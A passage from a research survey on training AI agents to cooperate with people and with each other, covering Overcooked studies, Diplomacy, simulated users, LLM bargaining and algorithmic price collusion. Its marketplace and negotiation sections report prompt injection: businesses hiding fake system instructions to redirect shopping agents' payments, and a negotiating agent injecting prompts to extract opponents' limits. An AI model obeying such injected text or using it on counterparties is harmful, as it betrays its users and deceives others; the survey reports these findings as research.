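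Another approach is to search deliberately for different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains each new partner to score well with itself but badly with the partners already in the collection. In a trial with people, the CoMeDi agent was the only one to score significantly higher than an expert human partner (p = 0.045). The people in the trial followed several conventions, and the one that self-play had found suited only half of the situations in which conventions differed.

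### Generating partners from a few human games

Recorded human games were few, and simulated partners did not cover all the ways people play. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the two in a method called GAMMA, described in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*.

GAMMA first trains a generative model of partners. One part, the encoder, reads a recorded game g and summarises the player's style as 16 numbers, written z. The other part, the decoder, predicts each action aₜ from z and the game so far. Training maximises

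E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, game so far)] − β · KL(q(z | g) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards accurate predictions, as in behaviour cloning. The second is a penalty with weight β. In it, q(z | g) is the encoder's estimate of the player's style, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this estimate is from the standard normal distribution N(0, I). The penalty keeps similar styles close together, so new values of z produce plausible new players, including ones whose style lies between those in the data.

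The agent then trains by reinforcement learning with a newly generated partner in each game. Its objective is the average of J(π, ρ_z) over random values of z, where ρ_z is the partner with style z. The recorded games can come from people, simulated agents or both. In the version that uses both, the model learns mainly from simulated games and then from a small number of human ones. The researchers encode the human games, find their average style, and draw most training partners from styles close to it.

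Eighty people played with nine kinds of agent in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. Multi-strategy Counter offered both onion and tomato soup, so a wrong ingredient could ruin a dish. The table shows average team scores.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from that population | 58 | 65 |
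| CoMeDi population | 57 | 27 |
| Partners generated from that population | 72 | 35 |
| Population rewarded for varied actions | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from that population | 81 | 88 |
| Clone of human players | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human games | 60 | 78 |
| Partners generated from the varied-action population and human games | 91 | 93 |

The ranking was the reverse of the one in the Fictitious Co-Play experiment. In both kitchens, the agent trained with a clone of human players scored at least twice as high as the agent trained with a Fictitious Co-Play population. Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents instead of 32, but a reduction of this size had lowered the score with the proxy by only about 14 per cent in the earlier experiment. The clone-trained agent did especially well in the kitchen with two soups, where players had to guess each other's plans and CoMeDi's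 population had never learned to use tomatoes.

The mixture of simulated and human games gave the best result in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the most competitive earlier methods by 60 and 43 per cent, but in their table of scores it leads the best earlier method in each kitchen by only about 20 and 9 per cent. Its lead over the clone-trained agent in the two-soup kitchen could be due to chance (p = 0.43).

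Comparing the last row with the same population without human games better shows what human data add. Adding those games raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the other kitchen, where the gain is small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. Human data helped, but much of the benefit came from generating a wider range of partners.

### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

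An agent might fail with a new partner because the two follow incompatible conventions or because the partner leads it into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes in a cross-play test without people.

Researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten others by self-play from unusual starting positions. They found these positions by repeatedly pairing agents from different runs during training and saving some of the situations that arose. Each agent in the second group then practised from these positions only with copies of itself, so it could become familiar with the situations that other partners create but could not agree on a convention with those partners.

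| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copies | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Extra starting positions: own copies | Extra starting positions: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

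The first two kitchens had hardly any loss to begin with. The extra positions cut the proportional loss from 31 to about 4 per cent in Forced Coordination, from 55 to 26 per cent in Coordination Ring, and from 64 to 24 per cent in Counter Circuit.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations and that the game is a poor test of coordination. This conclusion best fits the results from the Forced Coordination kitchen. In the other two kitchens, a loss of about a quarter remained, and conventions may account for part of it. Still, the finding weakens the Overcooked evidence for separate training. If self-play agents fail with people mainly because they have practised in too few situations, wider practice may be enough, whoever the partner is.

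The researchers then designed kitchens in which wider practice is not enough. The required recipe varies, and only one player can see it. In some of these kitchens, that player can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but pressing it loses them points. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing a code, such as placing a particular ingredient on a counter. An agent from another run does not know the code and may repeatedly serve the wrong soup, which loses points for both players.

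In the simplest kitchen with a button, self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar agents from other runs. Practice from extra starting positions raised the score with unfamiliar agents only to −17. Fictitious Co-Play did best with unfamiliar agents, scoring 46, but reached only 64 with its own copies. None of the methods came close to solving all the new kitchens, although Gessler and colleagues note that they used a small population for Fictitious Co-Play.

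These tests involved machines only. People cannot be expected to know a code that two agents invented either, but they may work out what an ingredient on the counter means or teach the agent their own code. To benefit from this, an agent would have to learn during the game, and the methods lacked that ability.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

The most recent approach varies both the partner and the environment. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on thousands of computer-generated kitchens. An earlier group had found that self-play across many kitchens already produces agents that work fairly well with people, because habits that suit only one kitchen no longer help.

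Zhang and colleagues trained a population of such agents and, as in Fictitious Co-Play, saved each one early, midway and late in training. They then trained a new agent with a random partner in a random kitchen. This agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. To predict this accurately, it has to anticipate its partner's move, so the task encourages it to learn how partners behave.

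A simple foraging game shows why training in varied kitchens alone may not be enough. The game has two goals, and its two agents score only if they both go to the same one. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

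In the human trial, 73 participants played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with six kinds of agent. The new agent achieved the highest average score, and participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained specifically for the kitchen they were tested in.

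The agent also used a single policy to adjust to its partner's skill, without being told which type of partner it had. In one situation in Coordination Ring, one pot needed one more onion and another needed two more. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the second pot, apparently leaving the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to complete the first pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

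This result shows how far an agent can get with people without training on human data. It does not show that such data are unnecessary, because none of the six agents in the trial had trained on them. The natural comparison would have been with the best version of GAMMA, which uses human games. The trial also used the original kitchens, where Gessler and colleagues found little need for agreed conventions. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing on the newer ones.

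### Keeping self-play close to human play

Human-regularised training combines the two sources in another way. The agent learns by reinforcement learning but pays a penalty for moving far from a policy copied from people. Let Q(a) be the return the agent expects from action a, and let π_H be the copied policy. In each situation, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_H).

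The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy makes each action's probability proportional to

π_H(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people pass on the left 90 per cent of the time. If both sides are equally good for the agent, it follows this custom and also passes on the left 90 per cent of the time, whatever the value of λ. If passing on the right is worth 1 point more, the agent does so 23 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and 94 per cent of the time with λ = 0.2.

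Researchers developed this approach for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control European powers and compete for territory. All players reveal their moves at once, and attacks often need another player's support. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they can propose or accept an alliance only through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tried self-play without human data. Their agent reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of the game. That version is zero-sum, so the guarantee for self-play described earlier applies. In the full seven-player game, the same approach produced an agent whose play was incompatible with that of agents built from human games. They took this as evidence that the full game has several equilibria, so that conventions can clash.

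In 2022 Bakhtin and colleagues reported the results of the regularised approach in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, started from a policy copied from human games and then trained through self-play with the penalty. λ varied during training, so the simulated players ranged from those that closely imitated people to those that played mostly to win.

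Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one machine and six people. The two versions finished first and third in the ratings, and both had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games. An agent trained by self-play without human data and another trained to respond to imitated human play also took part, and both scored lower.

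This is strong evidence that machines should learn from human data if they depend on people's support. It provides less evidence about how people act when they know which partner is a machine. The players knew that every game included a machine but not which player it was, so they could not easily treat it differently.

### Records of people playing with an agent

All the human data used to train agents in the Overcooked and Diplomacy experiments came from people's ordinary play, not from games with a partner they knew to be a machine. The trials also produced many records of people playing with agents, including 2,280 games in the trial by Strouse and colleagues. Carroll and colleagues told their participants that they would play with an AI, and both Liang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues called the partner "the agent" in their questionnaires. The researchers used these games to compare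 agents but did not train new ones on them.

Carroll and colleagues used their records to check the human models. The clones, trained on games between people, predicted how people moved when playing with an agent much better than the self-play agents did, but less well than they predicted the proxy's moves. In two of the five kitchens, the clone used as a training partner modeled people very poorly. The researchers suggested regularly collecting new games between people and the latest agent, and refitting the clone each time.

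A simple experiment could show what such data add. Researchers would fit one clone to games between people and another to the same number of games in which people knew they were playing with an agent. They would then train a new agent with each clone and test both agents with new participants who know their partner is an agent. A third clone, fitted to games in which people played with an agent but believed it was human, would separate the effect of knowing the partner is an agent from the effect of how the agent behaves.

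The second clone would imitate people who stand in the agent's way to see what happens, so an agent trained with it might learn to go round them or cook alone. In human-regularised training, human-machine records could improve predictions of what people will do, while human-human records continue to guide the agent's own moves. People who recognise a machine may treat it differently but still expect it to follow their customs.

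The records would have to come from games with several different agents. People who played with the self-play agents in Cramped Room learned to stay out of the agents' fixed route. A clone trained only on those games would also step aside, and the next agent trained with that clone would learn that it never has to give way.

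## Language-model agents with human users and with each other

Unlike the Overcooked researchers, chatbot developers train on records of people dealing with a machine, and they have far more data. The public collection WildChat holds 478,498 English conversations between people and ChatGPT, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025). Language models therefore come closer than most systems to the separate training that Tsvetkova and colleagues proposed.

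### What a language model learns from

Training starts with human-human data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text that people mostly wrote for other people. The resulting base model can continue a text but has no particular role. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They train it on example exchanges between a user and an assistant, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly.

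Post-training thus already trains models separately for human-machine interaction, but only in the assistant's role. An agent that shops for someone has to act as the customer, and assistant training seems to make models worse at that. Naous and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user who had asked a multiple-choice question. When the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer, GPT-4o stopped acting as the user and answered the question itself about 60 per cent of the time. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o dropped its original request in 29 per cent of cases.

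The researchers then trained a model called UserLM-8b on the other half of the WildChat conversations to predict what the person would write next. It kept to the user's role in 94 per cent of cases and to the original request in 95 per cent. Starting from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant, so training for one side of a conversation had made the model somewhat worse at the other.

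UserLM-8b is a human proxy fitted to human-machine data. To measure how well it predicts people, Naous and colleagues used perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier text)),

where x₁ to x_N are the tokens that people actually wrote. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 7 equally likely tokens. On a separate set of conversations with chatbots, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 40.9 for the base model it started from and 36.3 for the assistant version of that model.

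Text that people write for each other is therefore a poor guide to what they type to a chatbot. But the kind of training data can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier user model that was also trained on conversations between people and chatbots had a perplexity of 30.2.

People also report writing differently for machines. In a small survey for *What should I say?*, Adkins (2024) asked adults how they talk to AI systems. Of the 89 who answered these questions, 68 agreed that they change their phrasing to help an AI understand them, and only 10 said they phrase things as they would for a friend. Adkins did not ask about human strangers, for whom respondents might also choose their words more carefully.

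In post-training, developers often use example exchanges that other models have generated. These examples still consist of a user and an assistant, so they teach the model little about dealing with another company's agent. In use, a message from such an agent often arrives in the place reserved for the user, and the model cannot tell that a machine wrote it unless the message shows this. Developers thus have one policy for both people and machines, and most of its training is designed for a human partner.

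### A negotiator trained against a copy of people

Before general-purpose chatbots, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues built a negotiating agent from records of people negotiating. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), they collected 5,808 written negotiations between pairs of crowd workers. Each pair had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but the two valued them differently and could not see each other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

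The researchers first trained a network to copy these dialogues. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then improved it by reinforcement learning, with a fixed copy of the original network as its partner. Separately, they also improved the agent by having it plan ahead. It drafted ten possible replies, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the reply with the best average result.

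The partner had to stay fixed because, when both agents learned, their language drifted away from human usage. The reward depended only on how they divided the items, so they could change what words meant without penalty as long as they still reached a deal. Self-play agents in the newer Overcooked kitchens similarly invented codes with ingredients. As a further safeguard, Lewis and colleagues followed every four reinforcement-learning updates with one update on the human dialogues.

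The table shows average points, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Negotiator | Points with the copy of people | Points with real people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of human dialogues | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues write that reinforcement learning improved results with people, but this is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal. When failed negotiations are counted, the training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points with its training partner and lowered it by 0.4 with people. The agent had learned to repeat the same demand in different words. Its training partner tended to give in, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

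The participants believed they were negotiating with a person, so the machine penalty cannot explain the gap. The training partner was a poor model of how people negotiate even with each other, perhaps because the dialogues it imitated contained few opponents as stubborn as the trained agent.

Developers now usually build a negotiator by describing the task in a general language model's instructions, rather than by training a model on a few thousand dialogues. The basic method for training the general model is still pretraining on human text followed by reinforcement learning. Post-training commonly includes a penalty for diverging from the earlier model, like the one in human-regularised training.

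### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers are again using fixed copies of people, this time as simulated customers for testing assistants. In the benchmark τ-bench, a language model plays the customer while an agent handles 115 requests to an online shop and 50 to an airline. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also studies the benchmark's simulated users, the agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in exactly the right state and tells the customer everything the task requires.

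Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, failed in 36.4 per cent of conversations with people but in only 22.2 per cent with the easiest simulator. A developer who relied on that simulator would miss about two in five of the failures.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave all the details at once, while real people often left some out, and they seldom accused the agent of anything when it made mistakes. GPT-4o's messages differed from people's in several ways:

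| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task results and customer ratings into a score from 0 to 100 for how closely simulators resembled people. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When the researchers used their findings to rewrite one simulator's instructions so that it would act more like a person, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

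A model trained to imitate users makes a harder test for an assistant, though not necessarily a more accurate one. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 maths and programming problems. GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 per cent when the user was UserLM-8b, which was trained in this way. The researchers regard the lower figure as more realistic, but the comparison included no real users. UserLM-8b also often added demands that were not in the original problem, such as a particular name for a function, which may explain some of the drop.

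The study by Zhou and colleagues included UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate users or human behaviour. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as the customer service agent. An agent can therefore look better than it is when tested with prompted assistants, and worse when tested with specialised user models.

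A simulator can also mislead developers when it grades the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's replies as much more human-like than people did, by 55 per cent of the rating scale, and reported being more willing to use the agent again. The automatic score measured satisfaction little better. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33 per cent of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. An agent trained to maximise either signal would not necessarily serve customers better.

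The people in this experiment were crowd workers playing assigned roles. Customers who have actually lost a booking may be angrier, give less information or give up sooner, in which case even the 63.6 per cent may be too high.

### One bargaining game for people and machines

If language models learn mainly from human text, they might bargain as people do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people, two language models from 2024 and a custom statistical agent in the same game.

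Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but the other colours have a different, private value for each player. For example, a blue chip might be worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another. If the first gives the second five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 (5 × $0.30) and the second gains $2.00 (5 × $0.40). Players take turns to propose such trades, and the other two accept or refuse. The researchers measured the total gain as a share of the most the group could have gained without leaving anyone worse off.

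The statistical agent is Bayesian, meaning that it keeps a probability for every combination of values its partners might have and rules out those that conflict with their answers. It proposes the trade with the highest

own gain × probability that at least one partner accepts.

Groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent and GPT-4o 62 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 per cent across the versions.

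People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. This looked fair because players could not see each other's values, but as the example shows, an even swap of chips can give one player a larger gain. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, up to five for one, and sometimes lost money on a trade they had proposed. They also gave away chips early that they later needed for better trades. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and other players often refused.

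Qian and colleagues had each kind of player trade only with its own kind. This suited the Bayesian agent especially well, because it assumes that partners accept any trade that benefits them, and its partners were programmed to do so. It might do much worse with people, who often refuse offers they find unfair. GPT-4o lost little by being generous while its partners were equally generous, but a Bayesian partner would accept its offers without being generous in return. The similar totals for people and GPT-4o are therefore no evidence that one could replace the other in a mixed market.

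### Offers to a person and to another AI

A single policy for both people and machines would have to change its behaviour depending on the partner. Language models do this when told which kind of partner they have, but not in a consistent direction. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose a division in the ultimatum game, with stakes from 10 to 10,000 dollars. The model either decided for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described the responder as a person or as another AI. In separate prompts, they asked for the smallest share the model would accept.

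The change in the table takes account of the stake and of whether the model was advising a person.

| Model | Average share offered | Change when the responder is an AI instead of a person | Average smallest share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33% | −27 points | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | +24 points | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | −7 points | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −13 points | 36% |
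| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | +2 points (not significant) | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | −7 points | 47% |

Four of the models offered less to an AI than to a person, as people often do in laboratory experiments. Gemma offered much more to an AI. The larger Llama model offered similar amounts to both, but its offers varied greatly with its own role. With 10 dollars to divide, it offered another AI about 92 per cent when playing for itself and about 20 per cent when advising a person.

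The models did not play against actual opponents, but their answers suggest how they would fare. A copy of GPT-5 mini would accept its average offer of 8 per cent, because it would accept almost anything. But the offer is below the average minimum of every other model in the table, so GPT-5 mini would often end up with nothing when dealing with them, which tests with copies alone would not reveal.

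Adjusting to the partner's type also creates an incentive to lie about it. If DeepSeek's model offers 27 points more to a person, another company's agent can profit by claiming to be human. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that post-training explains the most generous offers, since it rewards politeness and helpfulness. But they tested mostly small models with imaginary money, and did not compare the models before and after post-training.

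### Agents that trade with each other

Researchers at Microsoft built a whole market of language-model agents. In the experiments that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe, one set of agents shopped for imaginary customers and another represented imaginary restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain from a purchase was

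V · F − P,

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wanted and 0 if anything is missing.

When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they got more search results. In one restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' gains by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

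The agents also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never chose the third. People also settle for an acceptable offer when looking further takes effort, but a program can compare three offers in moments. If shopping agents behave this way, a business gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its prices. Bansal and colleagues had no human shoppers for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much stronger this habit is in machines.

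Other failures have no close counterpart in human trade. Some businesses in the simulation hid fake system instructions in their descriptions to make shopping agents choose them. This technique, called prompt injection, often redirected all payments by GPT-4o and two small open models but had virtually no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Conversations between assistants can also go on too long if each agent waits for the other to finish and they keep exchanging pleasantries. When Naous and colleagues asked ordinary assistants to play the user, the assistants rarely ended a conversation where the real person had. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with people's endings, they scored between 1 and 15, while UserLM-8b scored 64.

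Yet much of what works between people also works between these agents. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations overall. The researchers used another language model to score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

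Warm agents reached more deals and so earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. But they earned less per deal than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. Both patterns match research on human negotiators. The results are correlations, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

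The agent that claimed the most value succeeded by using prompt injection to get opponents to reveal what they would accept, then pressing them for it. It ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on opponents' ratings of the experience. The best all-round agent prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and hid its reasoning from the other side. It reached a deal 81 per cent of the time and ranked near the top for both its own earnings and its opponents' satisfaction.

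All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and differed only in their instructions. They therefore shared a language and most of their habits, which agents from different companies might not. People also negotiated with the agents 1,550 times, and their ratings of the experience correlated moderately with the agents' own (r = 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues had not yet collected enough of these negotiations to rank the agents by how well they did with people.

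In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, announced in April 2026, AI agents traded real goods rather than simulated ones. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. The company's model, Claude, first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then traded over the office messaging system, and nobody could approve or stop a deal.

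PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that AI agents closed 186 deals in one week, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, or roughly 22 dollars each. Claude represented both sides, and the people it represented were colleagues with little reason to cheat each other. The trial is evidence that agents can complete small trades unsupervised, but it was an easy test of machine-machine interaction. Agents that set prices against each other pose a different problem, covered in the next section, because trade can run smoothly while customers pay too much.

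### Training language models against each other

Developers can train language models together by reinforcement learning, as well as test them together. *SPIRAL*, a 2025 paper by Bo Liu and others, uses self-play in zero-sum games to improve models' reasoning. Better reasoning may help an agent with any partner, but self-play's guarantee in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to haggling or customer service.

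Today's models also have a better starting point than the agents of 2017 because pretraining has already given them a language they share with people. Penalizing drift from that language can keep them intelligible while they learn from each other. But an agent can write perfect English and still negotiate in a way that people won't accept. The agent that Lewis and colleagues trained could still converse with people, but people walked away from negotiations with it.

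Researchers therefore need to test directly whether gains from such training carry over to people. They would measure the agent's improvement both with its training partners and with people, and would count failed deals as well as successful ones. Training with simulated customers carries the same risk as training with the 2017 model that imitated people. Simulated customers who are always patient and provide every detail at once give the agent no practice in asking for missing information or calming someone down.

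The Overcooked experiments suggest training with a wider range of partners, here both the overly cooperative assistants and the more difficult user models. To balance cost and realism in testing, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents on all tasks with simulators, have people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

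## Pricing and trading algorithms in simulations, laboratory markets and real markets

Firms that sell the same product can earn more, at their customers' expense, if they all keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. Economists call this collusion, and it is tacit if the firms only react to each other's prices and never make an agreement. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, partly because regulators consider tacit collusion very difficult for people to achieve. Pricing algorithms that learn by competing with each other may achieve it more easily.

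### How a pricing algorithm learns

Most research on this question uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation s and a column for each action a. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing the actions with the highest estimates afterwards. In pricing, the situation is usually the prices all firms charged in the previous period, and the action is the firm's next price.

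After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest entry in the row for s′. The discount factor δ is the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now. The learning rate α is the weight given to the new information.

The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest entry, but with probability ε it picks a price at random. This exploration lets it learn what other prices would earn. Researchers often set ε = e^(−βt), so that the algorithm explores less as the number of periods t grows.

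The update rule has no explicit term for rivals, so they affect what the algorithm learns only through its profits and the prices they charge. When two algorithms learn at once, each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing, and no general theorem guarantees that their prices will stabilise.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses a market simple enough to show how collusion can survive this process. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest firm if its price is 4 or less. The firms have no costs, choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and share the customers if they tie. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price.

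With two firms, each earns 30 per period if both charge 1, and 120 if both charge 4. A firm that charges 3 while its rival charges 4 wins all the customers and earns 180. The most successful algorithms learned to charge 4 if both firms had just charged 4 or both had just charged 1, and to charge 1 otherwise. Game theorists call this strategy "win-stay, lose-shift".

If both firms follow it and δ is 0.95, staying at 4 is worth 120/(1 − 0.95) = 2,400. Cutting the price to 3 earns 180 at once, but both firms then charge 1 for a period before returning to 4. The price cut is therefore worth

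180 + 0.95 × 30 + 0.95² × 2,400 ≈ 2,375.

Because this is less than 2,400, an algorithm with accurate estimates keeps its price at 4.

With three firms, the same strategy no longer sustains the high price. Each firm earns only 80 when all charge 4, and 20 when all charge 1. A firm that cuts its price to 3 gains 100 immediately and loses only 60 in the next period.

### High prices without an agreement

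The best-known simulations use a more realistic market. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two firms sold similar but not identical products, so a firm that cut its price won only some of its rival's customers. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices, from below the competitive level to above the monopoly level. It based each choice on both firms' last prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

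The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit if the firms priced like a monopoly. Competition gives a gain of 0 and perfect collusion gives 100 per cent. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. In the combination they studied most closely it was 85 per cent.

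High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm that made the first cut lost more than it gained.

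After a small forced cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next period. This could be a punishment, whereas a system drifting back to its usual prices would not cut them further. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, future profits counted for little, so collusion offered little benefit. The algorithms then priced much more competitively, and the gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one.

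By the standards of the Overcooked experiments, these algorithms work together very well. They settle on a shared way of behaving and return to it after a disruption. But their reward counts only the firm's profit, and the extra profit comes from customers. Whether it helps to train machines with other machines therefore depends on whether the reward takes account of everyone the machines affect.

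Collusion weakened but did not disappear in less favourable markets. The profit gain fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four. It was still 71 per cent when one of two firms had much lower costs than the other. Random changes in demand lowered it to between 70 and 80 per cent. The largest obstacle was a firm that entered and left the market at random, which cut the gain to below 60 per cent and made punishments milder.

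### Training time and unfamiliar rivals

This may not happen in practice, partly because the algorithms take so long to learn. Calvano and colleagues counted an algorithm as fully trained once its best price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, training took an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes.

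Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before training ends, and that firms can train algorithms in a simulated market, where training takes seconds. More advanced algorithms may also learn faster. Q-learning updates one entry in a table at a time, while methods that estimate the whole table together can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices.

Another problem with training in simulation is that a firm doesn't know which algorithm its rival will use. Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, much as in the cross-play tests described earlier, and the average profit gain immediately fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. Most of what the algorithms had learned about colluding applied only to the rival they had trained with.

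But they kept learning, and the new pairs' behavior stabilized in less than a tenth of the original training time. Their final profit gain was somewhat lower than before, but it reached the original level when the researchers turned exploration back on. Separate training may therefore delay collusion without preventing it.

Firms can also choose algorithms that are likely to work with strangers. Werner trained millions of them and scored each by

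Ψ = Γ · average of V(s).

V(s) is the highest entry in the row for situation s, and Γ is the share of situations in which the algorithm gives the best response to its training rivals. So a high score requires both good expected profits, even in unusual situations, and a strategy that rivals cannot easily exploit.

In two-firm markets, the 100 algorithms with the highest scores had all learned the win-stay, lose-shift strategy described above. Two firms that each picked one of these algorithms could collude from the start, even if they had trained them separately. In three-firm markets, the best algorithms varied much more. About half used longer punishments, and most of these punishment patterns were unique within the group.

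### People and algorithms in the same market

Werner then compared algorithms with people in the same market. The 313 participants played three games, each with a 95 per cent chance of continuing after every round. They knew which firms used an algorithm but not what strategy it followed. The algorithm was the highest-scoring one from the simulations and no longer learned. Its profits always went to another participant.

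The table shows average market prices, where 1 is competitive and 4 is the monopoly price.

| Number of firms using an algorithm | Two-firm market | Three-firm market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

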